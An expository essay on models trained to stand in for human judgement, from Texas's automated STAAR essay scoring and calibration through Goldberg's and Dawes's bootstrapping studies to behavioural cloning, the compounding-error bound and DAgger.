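# Learned classifiers as proxies for human judgement, and how they hold up beyond their training labels

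## What it means for a model to stand in for human judgement

A learned proxy is a model trained on human-labelled examples and then used in place of fresh human judgement. Examples include spam filters, essay-scoring engines, and reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's responses. People build these proxies because careful judgement is slow and expensive, while a trained model can score another million items at almost no extra cost.

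Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated scoring engine to score written answers in its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The Texas Education Agency gathered 3,000 answers and had people score them in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024), and its contractors fitted the engine to reproduce those scores. In spring 2024 the engine scored nearly 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. About 72% of them, some seven million, received no other score, according to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. People also scored the rest, and their scores replaced the engine's.

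The engine was adopted to save money. A 2023 redesign gave the test six to seven times as many written questions, and The Austin Chronicle reports that scoring them all by hand would have cost up to $20 million more a year. Reports differ on how many scorers the engine replaced. The Tribune reports that their number fell from about 6,000 to under 2,000, while the Chronicle reports a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000.

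The judge is the person or group whose verdicts a proxy imitates. A label is the judge's verdict on one example, such as "spam", "two points out of three" or "answer A is better than answer B". A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories; a model that gives a number on a scale differs only in the form of its output. The criterion is whatever the judgement is about. For an essay, it is how good the writing is, which may differ from the score somebody gave it.

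### What a held-out test measures

Before fitting a proxy, its builders split the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out set. They fit the model to the training set and then test it on the held-out set, because a model with enough capacity can memorise the labels it was trained on. Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the model's output matches the label.

Suppose an engine matches the human score on 405 of 450 held-out essays, or 90%. Assume also that the builders drew those essays at random from the training distribution, which is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which they drew their labelled examples. The standard error is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 450), about 1.4 percentage points, so the engine's accuracy over the whole distribution is probably within three points of 90%. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an essay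 on what induction can guarantee, gives the general form of the argument. If the set of candidate models is small enough, in a technical sense, then the model that best fits the training set will very probably come close to the best possible score on new examples from the same distribution. If the new examples come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer holds.

A proxy's accuracy is an average over the essays it is tested on, so it depends on the mix of essays. For example, a proxy might be right on 95% of ordinary essays and 45% of unusual ones. If unusual essays make up a tenth of the held-out set, its accuracy there is 90%. If they make up half of the essays it later receives, its accuracy falls to 70%, even though it treats each essay exactly as before.

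The Texas agency clearly has this problem in mind. Its contractors first fit the engine to answers from earlier years, then refit it during the test on a random sample of that spring's answers, holding back about 15% of the sample as a check. The agency sends a random sample of about a tenth of all answers to human scorers to monitor the engine, and the contractors use the early part of it. The check therefore covers the first wave of pupils whose answers have human scores, and it applies to later test-takers only if they write in the same way.

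### Three gaps between a score and the truth

Even with a perfect sample, held-out accuracy only compares the proxy with labels, which are themselves a stand-in for what people want to know. There are three separate gaps between a proxy's score and the truth, and an invented medical example shows all of them.

A patient taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot what they can take for a sore knee. The chatbot answers that they should avoid ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding. It adds that paracetamol is the usual choice, but that anyone who needs it every day should have their clotting checked, because regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. The answer is accurate and safe, and deserves a score of five out of five.

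- **The proxy against the label.** The proxy gives the answer a two. The doctor who supplied the training labels would have given it a three. Long answers happened to earn high marks in the training set, this one is short, and the fitted model marks it down for that.
- **The label against the considered view.** The doctor's three was itself hasty. It was the hundred-and-eightieth answer of her evening, and she missed the sentence about ibuprofen. With ten minutes and a cup of coffee she would have given it a four.
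- **The considered view against the criterion.** She would still have held back the last point, because she believes that paracetamol does not affect warfarin and takes the warning for a needless scare. She is mistaken, and more time with the same beliefs will not help her.

The total error is the sum of the parts:

proxy − criterion = (proxy − label) + (label − considered view) + (considered view − criterion)

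2 − 5 = (2 − 3) + (3 − 4) + (4 − 5)

A held-out test measures only the gap between the classifier's output and the doctor's labels. More labels from the same tired doctor will shrink that gap, but they won't bring her labels closer to her considered view, or that view closer to the criterion. For her labels to reflect her considered view, the builders must give her more time or a colleague to argue with. Closing the gap between her view and the criterion requires evidence that doesn't depend on her judgement, such as clinical trials or patient outcomes.

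The bracketed terms can also have opposite signs. If the proxy had given the answer a five, it would have been right and the doctor wrong, but a held-out test would have counted a two-point error against the proxy.

People arguing about proxies often confuse these gaps. The Chronicle reports that Dallas's school district sent more than 5,000 machine-scored tests back for human rescoring, and that about a third received higher scores. This shows that the engine and a human scorer disagreed on those tests, but not which score better reflected the quality of the writing. The district had also chosen which tests to send.

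Texas takes some care over the labels. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), committees of educators discuss sample answers, agree on a score for each and write down their reasons. Individual scorers then train on those examples. A score that a committee has agreed on after discussion is closer to a considered view than one scorer's mark. However, the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and this standard measures only the gap between proxy and label.

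When the judge is a group, its members may still disagree however long they reflect. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) criticises training automatic raters on a single verdict per example, because one verdict hides the spread of opinion, and proposes training them to predict that spread. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* instead tries to reduce disagreement by breaking one broad rating of a health answer into precise yes-or-no questions, on which raters can more easily agree. Agreement is useful, but raters can agree and still be wrong, as when ten doctors share a false belief about paracetamol. For some judgements, such as which of two poems is better, there may be no criterion beyond the considered view of good readers, in which case only two of the three gaps apply.

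### How the inputs and the right labels can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a proxy receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability that an input x occurs with the correct label y. This distribution equals both P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y), so the shift can come from a change in any of these factors.

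In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right label for each input stays the same. For example, a proxy trained on health questions from adults might start to receive questions from teenagers, full of slang. A good answer to a question is still a good answer, but the proxy's training data included few questions like these. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons. If the builders can estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, they can give training examples of that kind proportionally more weight and refit the model. This method fails for inputs that the training distribution never contained, because there are no examples to reweight.

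In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but each category looks the same as before. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of people without flu do. In a month when 5% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. In a month when 30% have flu, the probability is about 77%. A proxy that still predicts "probably not flu" for feverish patients is now usually wrong about them. Bayes' theorem gives the correction if the new frequency is known.

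Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. The correct answer to "Can I get a free flu vaccination?" may change from one year to the next if the government changes the rules, though the patient types the same words. Dive into Deep Learning gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as another example. This kind of shift is the hardest to notice. In the textbook's extreme example, every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat". The pictures look the same as before, so only fresh labels can reveal that every output is now wrong.

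### Shift that the proxy brings about

Some shifts in the data, such as the spread of flu in winter, happen whether or not anyone has built a classifier, but others happen because people use one as a proxy. Dive into Deep Learning gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants find out, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

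*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general framework for predictions that are performative, meaning that acting on them changes the outcomes they were meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it estimates that the customer is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The paper replaces the single fixed distribution D of ordinary learning theory with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

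Perdomo and colleagues include a toy model of loan default. Suppose, for example, that customers with some feature default 70% of the time when there is no model, and that each percentage point by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. A model trained on the old data predicts 70%, and when the bank acts on that prediction, the rate rises to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the rate settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome match. A bank looking only at its forecasts would see nothing wrong at this point, even though its own model had raised the default rate by five points. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and they prove that repeated retraining reaches one if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the world responds mildly enough to changes in the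 model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the work since, counts deliberate attacks on a classifier as another case, because the attacker alters the input in response to the model. Something similar happens with reward models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how developers use them to filter and rank a language model's responses and to train the model itself. A policy (the system in training) rewarded by a proxy will shift towards whatever responses the proxy scores highly.

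### Calibration

Many proxies give a confidence with each verdict. A proxy is calibrated when its confidence matches its actual accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, and gets 80 right.

One can measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The invented table below does this for 1,000 verdicts on whether a health answer is acceptable. Because there are only two options, confidence in the chosen one is always at least one half, so five bins of equal width are enough.

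| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is the average of the differences, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

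ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

For the table, this is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.074. The proxy is overconfident by about seven percentage points on average, and by ten where it is most confident and people are least likely to check. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) applies the same measure to reward models by treating two competing responses as the two categories.

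A proxy can be well calibrated and still not be useful. One that gave a confidence of 0.746 to every verdict in the table would have a calibration error of zero, since 74.6% of the verdicts are correct, but it would not help anyone find the incorrect ones. Calibration also has the same two limits as held-out accuracy. First, "correct" usually means "matches the label", so the Texas engine's confidence values estimate how likely its score is to match a human's, not whether the human was right. Second, calibration is relative to a distribution. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points to an easily overlooked case, in which developers choose the comparisons that will teach a model the most. This changes the mix of comparisons, and a judge calibrated on the original mix may not be calibrated on the new one.

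### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) puts a number on how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new × ln(new / old)

Suppose a chatbot answers the warfarin question cautiously half the time and breezily half the time, and after further training it answers breezily 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The divergence would be zero if training had changed nothing, and infinite if the new chatbot gave some answer that the old one never gave.

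KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping the old and new distributions in the example gives 0.511. KL divergence does not measure whether a change was an improvement. For example, a chatbot that had gone from half cautious to 90% cautious would also have a divergence of 0.368.

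## When a model of an expert is more accurate than the expert

A learned proxy is sometimes more accurate than the judge who supplied its labels. Psychologists found this in the 1960s and 1970s with simple models, most of them weighted sums of a few numbers. They were interested in people who combine several imperfect clues into one forecast, such as a psychologist on a suicide-prevention line estimating how likely a caller is to attempt suicide.

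To model an expert, a researcher describes each case by the same numerical cues and asks the expert to rate every case. Linear regression then finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the ratings, without using the actual outcomes. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 article on judges of corn by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States. Psychologists call the method bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.

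Suppose a clinician's rating is 0.6 times a patient's paranoia score plus 0.4 times their schizophrenia score, give or take a point for tiredness or boredom. These errors are unrelated to the scores, so they largely cancel out over several hundred cases, and a regression of the ratings on the scores gives weights close to 0.6 and 0.4. The resulting model gives identical ratings to patients with identical scores, which the clinician may not do. If the clinician's weights are reasonably good, removing the random errors makes the ratings more accurate.

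The model also loses any valid rule that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, the clinician may have noticed that a high paranoia score means little when some other score is low. The regression discards that rule along with the noise. The model is more accurate than the clinician if removing the noise improves accuracy more than losing such rules reduces it.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

The classic test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores on a personality test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, in which a person loses contact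 with reality, or neurosis, a disturbance without that loss. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which would mean that just adding up the scores should work badly.

Goldberg fitted 11 weights to each clinician's ratings, then compared the clinician's and the model's ratings with the diagnoses. He measured validity, the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, which is 0 for useless ratings and 1 for perfect ones. The clinicians' mean validity was .28 and their models' was .31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the clinician they were fitted to, and no clinician beat their model by more than about .01. (Later accounts sometimes give the number as 26, or as all 29.) The average improvement was small, both means were low, and the effect varied across the seven groups of patients, from a gain of .10 to a loss of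 .07.

In that comparison, Goldberg tested the models on the same patients whose ratings he had used to fit them, so he repeated it on new cases. He built each model from some of the profiles and compared its accuracy with that of its clinician on the rest. The model was more accurate in 86% of comparisons when built from half of the profiles, in 79% when built from a seventh (123 profiles), and in 72% when built from a tenth.

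Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient to make a composite judge. The composite's validity was .35, well above the typical clinician's. But when he modelled the composite in the same way, the model's validity was slightly lower, at .33.

### The lens-model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed treating a judgement and the fact it concerns as two separate functions of the same cues. Later researchers turned this "lens model" into an equation. It uses two regressions, one predicting the judge's ratings from the cues and the other predicting the criterion from the same cues:

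ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **ra** is the judge's validity, the correlation between the ratings and the criterion.
- **Re** is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the world is from those cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It measures how closely the judge behaves like a linear formula.
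- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights produce nearly the same predictions as the best weights.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something true that the weighted sums miss, such as a pattern among the cues or a fact that is not on the list.

The model of the judge is itself a weighted sum, so its Rs is 1 and the second half of the equation vanishes. Its validity is therefore

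rm = G × Re

For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The model's validity should be .68 × .46 = .313, which matches the .31 he reported. For the clinician's validity, the first term of the equation is .313 × .77 = .241 and the second is .08 × .888 × .638 = .045. They add up to .286, against a reported .28. The small difference comes from rounding and from using averages over 29 clinicians.

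The model's advantage in these figures combines a gain and a loss. Its validity rises by .313 − .241 = .072 because it is perfectly consistent, and falls by .045 because a weighted sum can't express everything the clinician did well, leaving a net gain of .027.

For the composite judge, G was .72, Re was still .46, C was .13 and 1 − Rs was .11, half its value for individual clinicians. Clinicians' random errors rarely coincide, so averaging 29 ratings had already removed most of the noise, and perfect consistency now added only .036 to accuracy. The valid patterns that the clinicians shared survived the averaging and stood out more clearly, so discarding them reduced accuracy by .053. The model of the composite was therefore .017 less accurate than the composite itself.

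A low Rs does not prove that a clinician was inconsistent, though. Even a clinician who always followed the same complicated rule would have an Rs below 1, because a weighted sum would not reproduce the rule. But the gap shrank so far when Goldberg averaged the ratings, which suggests that much of it was noise.

Rs is also close to what a held-out test measures. The typical model's ratings correlated only .77 with its own clinician's, but on balance the differences brought the model's ratings closer to the diagnoses. A proxy that reproduced the clinician's ratings exactly would have scored 1 on a held-out test, but its validity would have been .28.

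Later studies have mostly agreed with Goldberg. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 judgement tasks and found a mean validity of .55 for judges and .64 for their models. Many of those tasks were artificial laboratory exercises. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks resembling real decisions and still found that models did better on average. They found no clear sign that the judge's expertise made a difference.

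A model of an expert is not always more accurate than the expert. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that models of clinicians and students who estimated people's IQs from their responses to Rorschach inkblots were worse than the judges by .14 to .19. Dawes describes another case in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers correctly classified 74% of the firms, and their models 72%. Goldberg then reanalysed the data. Many of the financial ratios used as cues had a few extreme values, and after he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models did better than their loan officers. So a small change in how the researcher scales the cues can reverse the result.

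### Random weights

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), Dawes wrote that he had been wrong in 1971 about why models of experts succeed. His explanation had been that an expert follows sound principles erratically and the model extracts the principles. Most people still explain the models' success this way.

Dawes had noticed a missing comparison. A model of an expert, unlike the expert, is consistent, but so is any formula, including one not based on the expert's judgements. So he had an assistant build 10,000 formulas with random weights for each data set. The assistant put the cues on a common scale, fixed the direction of each cue in advance (a higher schizophrenia score always counted towards psychosis, for example) and drew the size of its weight at random. Dawes also tried giving every cue the same weight.

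The table shows the average validities that Dawes reported in 1979. In the last row, people had to learn to estimate values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula based on size, shape and greyness.

| What was predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
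| The same grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The judges' own weights did clearly better than random ones only for the ellipses, and equal weights did better than both in every row. In Goldberg's data, the clinicians' weights contributed little, as the lens-model equation rm = G × Re shows. Re was .46, so random weights with a validity of .30 have a G of about .65, compared with .68 for the clinicians' weights.

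Random weights work because moderately wrong weights barely change a weighted sum. Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The sum X + 2Y gives more weight to Y, while 2X + Y gives more weight to X. The two sums have a covariance of 4 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or .80. If X and Y themselves have a correlation of .5, as test scores often might, the correlation between the sums rises to .93. Getting a sign wrong would ruin the formula. Each cue must also point in the same direction whatever the values of the others, as the schizophrenia score does.

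A good fit between a linear model and a judge's ratings is weak evidence about how the judge thinks. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit almost any data of this kind. People did choose the cues used in the successful formulas and decide whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes believed that experts' skill lies in knowing what to look for, and that they are much worse at combining that information.

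I think the old explanation is partly right. The clinicians were inconsistent, and a consistent formula avoids that problem. But the formula doesn't have to contain anything distinctive about the clinician it came from.

### The broken-leg case

Goldberg's clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so they had no chance to notice anything that their models lacked, but in ordinary practice an expert might. Meehl gave the standard example in 1954, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) repeats it. A sociologist's formula gives Professor X a .84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has broken his leg and is immobile in a hip cast. Anyone would now ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but there are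 many kinds of rare event, and together they may affect a fair number of cases.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that experts can generalise from it. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction about 1,000 patients. They agree on 800, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 200, where exactly one of them is right. If the clinician were right about more than half of those 200, the clinician would be more accurate overall. But in the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in only 8, although the clinicians had extra information in most of the studies. Grove and Meehl conclude that when clinicians depart from the formula, they tend to be wrong.

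That conclusion is a little too strong for the 64 near-ties, where departures from the formula must have helped about as often as they hurt. Grove and Meehl point out a more serious complication. Clinicians disagree with formulas for many reasons, and most disagreements may come from inconsistency or poor weights. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 disagreements involve a real broken leg, and that the clinician is right in 18 of those but in only 72 of the other 180. The clinician then gets 690 cases right in total, against 710 for the formula. A clinician who followed the formula everywhere except in those 20 cases would get 726 right. One who followed it in those 20 cases but kept disagreeing in the other 180 would get 674.

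Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how often experts use exceptions well. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this directly. The lens-model research offers an indirect clue, because C rises when judges make good use of facts outside the list of cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged .03 when the experimenter gave judges the cues and .13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. This suggests that judges pick up useful information that the researchers' models leave out, but the judges who found or assessed their own cues were not significantly more accurate overall.

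Grove and Meehl advise setting a high threshold for overriding a formula. A hip cast meets it easily, since anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees about what it prevents. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has reformed is harder for others to verify, and not everyone agrees about what it predicts. A proxy could instead pass unusual cases to a person, but a formula with no input for broken legs can't identify those cases.

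### Where the advantage carries over

Goldberg proposed modelling judges only where outcomes are unavailable. Where outcomes are available, researchers can fit the weights to them directly. In his data the best weights reached .46, and a simple formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two reached .44. None of the 29 clinicians or their models did as well. When there is no outcome to fit, as is often the case for essays and chatbot answers, a model of several people's pooled labels is a reasonable choice. The model of Goldberg's panel was slightly less accurate than the panel, but it was more accurate than the typical clinician and didn't take up anyone's time.

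A model of a judge is more consistent than the judge, but it still repeats any mistake that the judge makes every time. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, although a regression on the recorded features predicted survival. Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated the gain from replacing these doctors with models of their ratings at −.01. The models didn't help because they were trained on the overall ratings, so they reproduced the doctors' way of combining the features.

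Removing the noise also depends on the model being too simple to learn it. Eleven weights fitted to 861 ratings can't reproduce a clinician's lapses of attention. When Goldberg fitted the weights to only 33 ratings from one group of patients, the models did better than the clinicians in just 62% of comparisons. A reward model has far more capacity than a weighted sum, and it works from raw text, so it must also learn to find the cues that experts had supplied in these studies.

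Goldberg's new cases were different patients from the same hospitals. He divided the profiles by taking every second one, or every third, and so on, so each part had much the same mix of patients. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula will usually still work at another clinic, because rough weights do nearly as well as the best ones. That argument holds only if each cue still predicts the outcome in the same direction.

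## Imitating what experts do, and how small errors compound

Goldberg's clinicians rated one patient after another, and no rating affected which patient came next. In driving, however, each turn of the wheel changes the next view through the windscreen, so a proxy that steers a car helps determine its own future inputs.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to build such a proxy. The builders record an expert at work and label each situation with the action the expert took. In driving, for example, they label each camera image with the steering angle. They then fit a classifier or regression model to these pairs and use it as a policy that acts in the expert's place. Language models learn from human text in much the same way, with the words so far as the situation and the next word as the expert's action.

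Suppose a careful driver records ten hours on a motorway. She nearly always keeps within 20 centimetres of the middle of her lane, so nearly all the images show the road from there. The imitator steers slightly too far on one bend and ends up 40 centimetres off centre. It has few examples from that position, so its next action is less reliable and may take the car to 70 centimetres. The driver never drifted that far, so she never showed it how to steer back.

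The imitator has caused its own distribution shift, much as the bank did in Perdomo and colleagues' loan example. A held-out test doesn't reveal this shift, because its images also come from the expert's driving.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure). Let e be the imitator's error rate in the expert's situations, meaning how often it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps. Then

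cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²e

To see why, write e₁, e₂ and so on for the error rates at each step, which add up to Te. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert could have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that mistake, the imitator may be somewhere the expert never went, and e gives no information about how it will behave there. In the worst case it fails at every remaining step, which costs at most T. Adding up over all the steps gives

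extra cost ≤ e₁T + e₂T + … + e_T T = T × Te = T²e

For T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 failed steps per run. If each mistake caused only its own step to fail, the expected number would be Te = 0.1. The imitator would have the same 99.9% accuracy on held-out examples in either case.

Ten is the worst case, reached only if the imitator makes all its errors on the first step, going wrong there in a tenth of runs, and each error ruins all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly but the imitator still cannot recover from them, the expected number of failed steps is about 4.9. For a task of 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 failed steps, which is the whole task, so it rules out nothing.

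Drivers can recover from most errors, and Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that accounts for this. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. It might be three steps on a wide road and all T steps on a cliff road. The extra cost is at most uTe′, where e′ is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches.

The proof starts with a run that the expert drives throughout, then has the imitator drive the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change replaces one expert action with an imitator action, which adds at most u to the cost, and only when the two disagree. With u = 3 and e′ = 0.001, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.3. But an ordinary held-out test measures e, and to measure e′ somebody has to label the situations that the imitator gets into.

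### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for collecting those labels.

1. The expert performs the task, and the builders train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the builders record every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The builders add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
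5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In the motorway example, the third step produces images from 40 and 70 centimetres off centre, labelled "steer back". Builders can also let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, so that they don't fill the dataset with mistakes that later policies won't make. (Developers can treat a reward model similarly, by collecting fresh labels on the responses that a policy has started to give.)

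After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to have an extra cost of at most a constant plus uT times the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations collected. If mistakes are easy to recover from, cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires a bounded, strongly convex loss function, which rules out ordinary deep networks. At least one available policy must also be able to imitate the expert well in all the collected situations, including the strange ones. The figure of uT rounds assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proven requirement rises to the order of u²T². If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic.

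Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a linear model learned to predict the joystick position from the screen image, reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were very similar and contained little information about how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used about one lap of data per round, and the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

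In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from well back. The cloned player often walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because no example showed what to do from so close. DAgger's players also got stuck in early rounds of training, but the expert then labelled those positions. The best DAgger player travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,250 units long.

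Errors compounded much less in a handwriting task, where a model read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stayed the same. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy, cloning trained with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. These models were all linear, and their scores are now of historical interest.

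DAgger demands a lot from the expert. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes a robot oscillate, so people struggle to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert decides when to take over.

### When extra information makes an imitator worse

An imitator can also go wrong by learning to rely on the wrong part of its input. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light and braking almost always occur together in the recordings. When that policy drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. A policy trained on the same images with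 the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead, and it drives well.

Suppose the driver brakes once every 400 frames, for 20 frames at a time. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. It makes two errors in 400 frames, so it is 99.5% accurate, even though it will never brake when driving on its own.

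Causal confusion occurs when an imitator mistakes something correlated with the expert's actions for their cause. Misleading correlations can harm any classifier, but imitation has an additional source of them because the expert's past actions affect later observations. These effects predict the expert's next action well, but they no longer reliably indicate what the expert would do once the imitator's own actions produce them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread form called the copycat problem, in which an imitator with access to recent history learns to repeat the last action.

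De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, they printed the previous action as a small number on the screen. The policy with the extra number predicted held-out expert actions better than the ordinary policy but played worse. Across the tasks, policies with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up.

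They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path scored better on held-out driving than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When the two policies drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy with the history did worse on every driving measure.

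To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of the input variables, then find which subset is right. They either run the policies for different subsets and compare their rewards, or ask the expert about the situations where those policies disagree most. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. DAgger also helps, since an expert who sees a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off will still label the image "brake". But DAgger needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards.

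The search works less well on complicated inputs. In the video games, asking the expert was ineffective, and only trial runs helped. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ subsets to search. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot whose camera images become 153,600 variables. That is too many to try every subset, so the paper's method learns which variables to use while it trains the policy.

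### Replies to the quadratic bound

For years, researchers assumed that if a model learned only from recordings, its error could grow as T². Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this growth is often avoidable.

They analyse whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Only runs with a disagreement have any extra cost, and that extra cost is at most T, so the expected extra cost is at most Tp. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, p is the same whichever of them is in control. They pass through identical situations until they first disagree, so moving from the expert's situations to the imitator's doesn't increase p.

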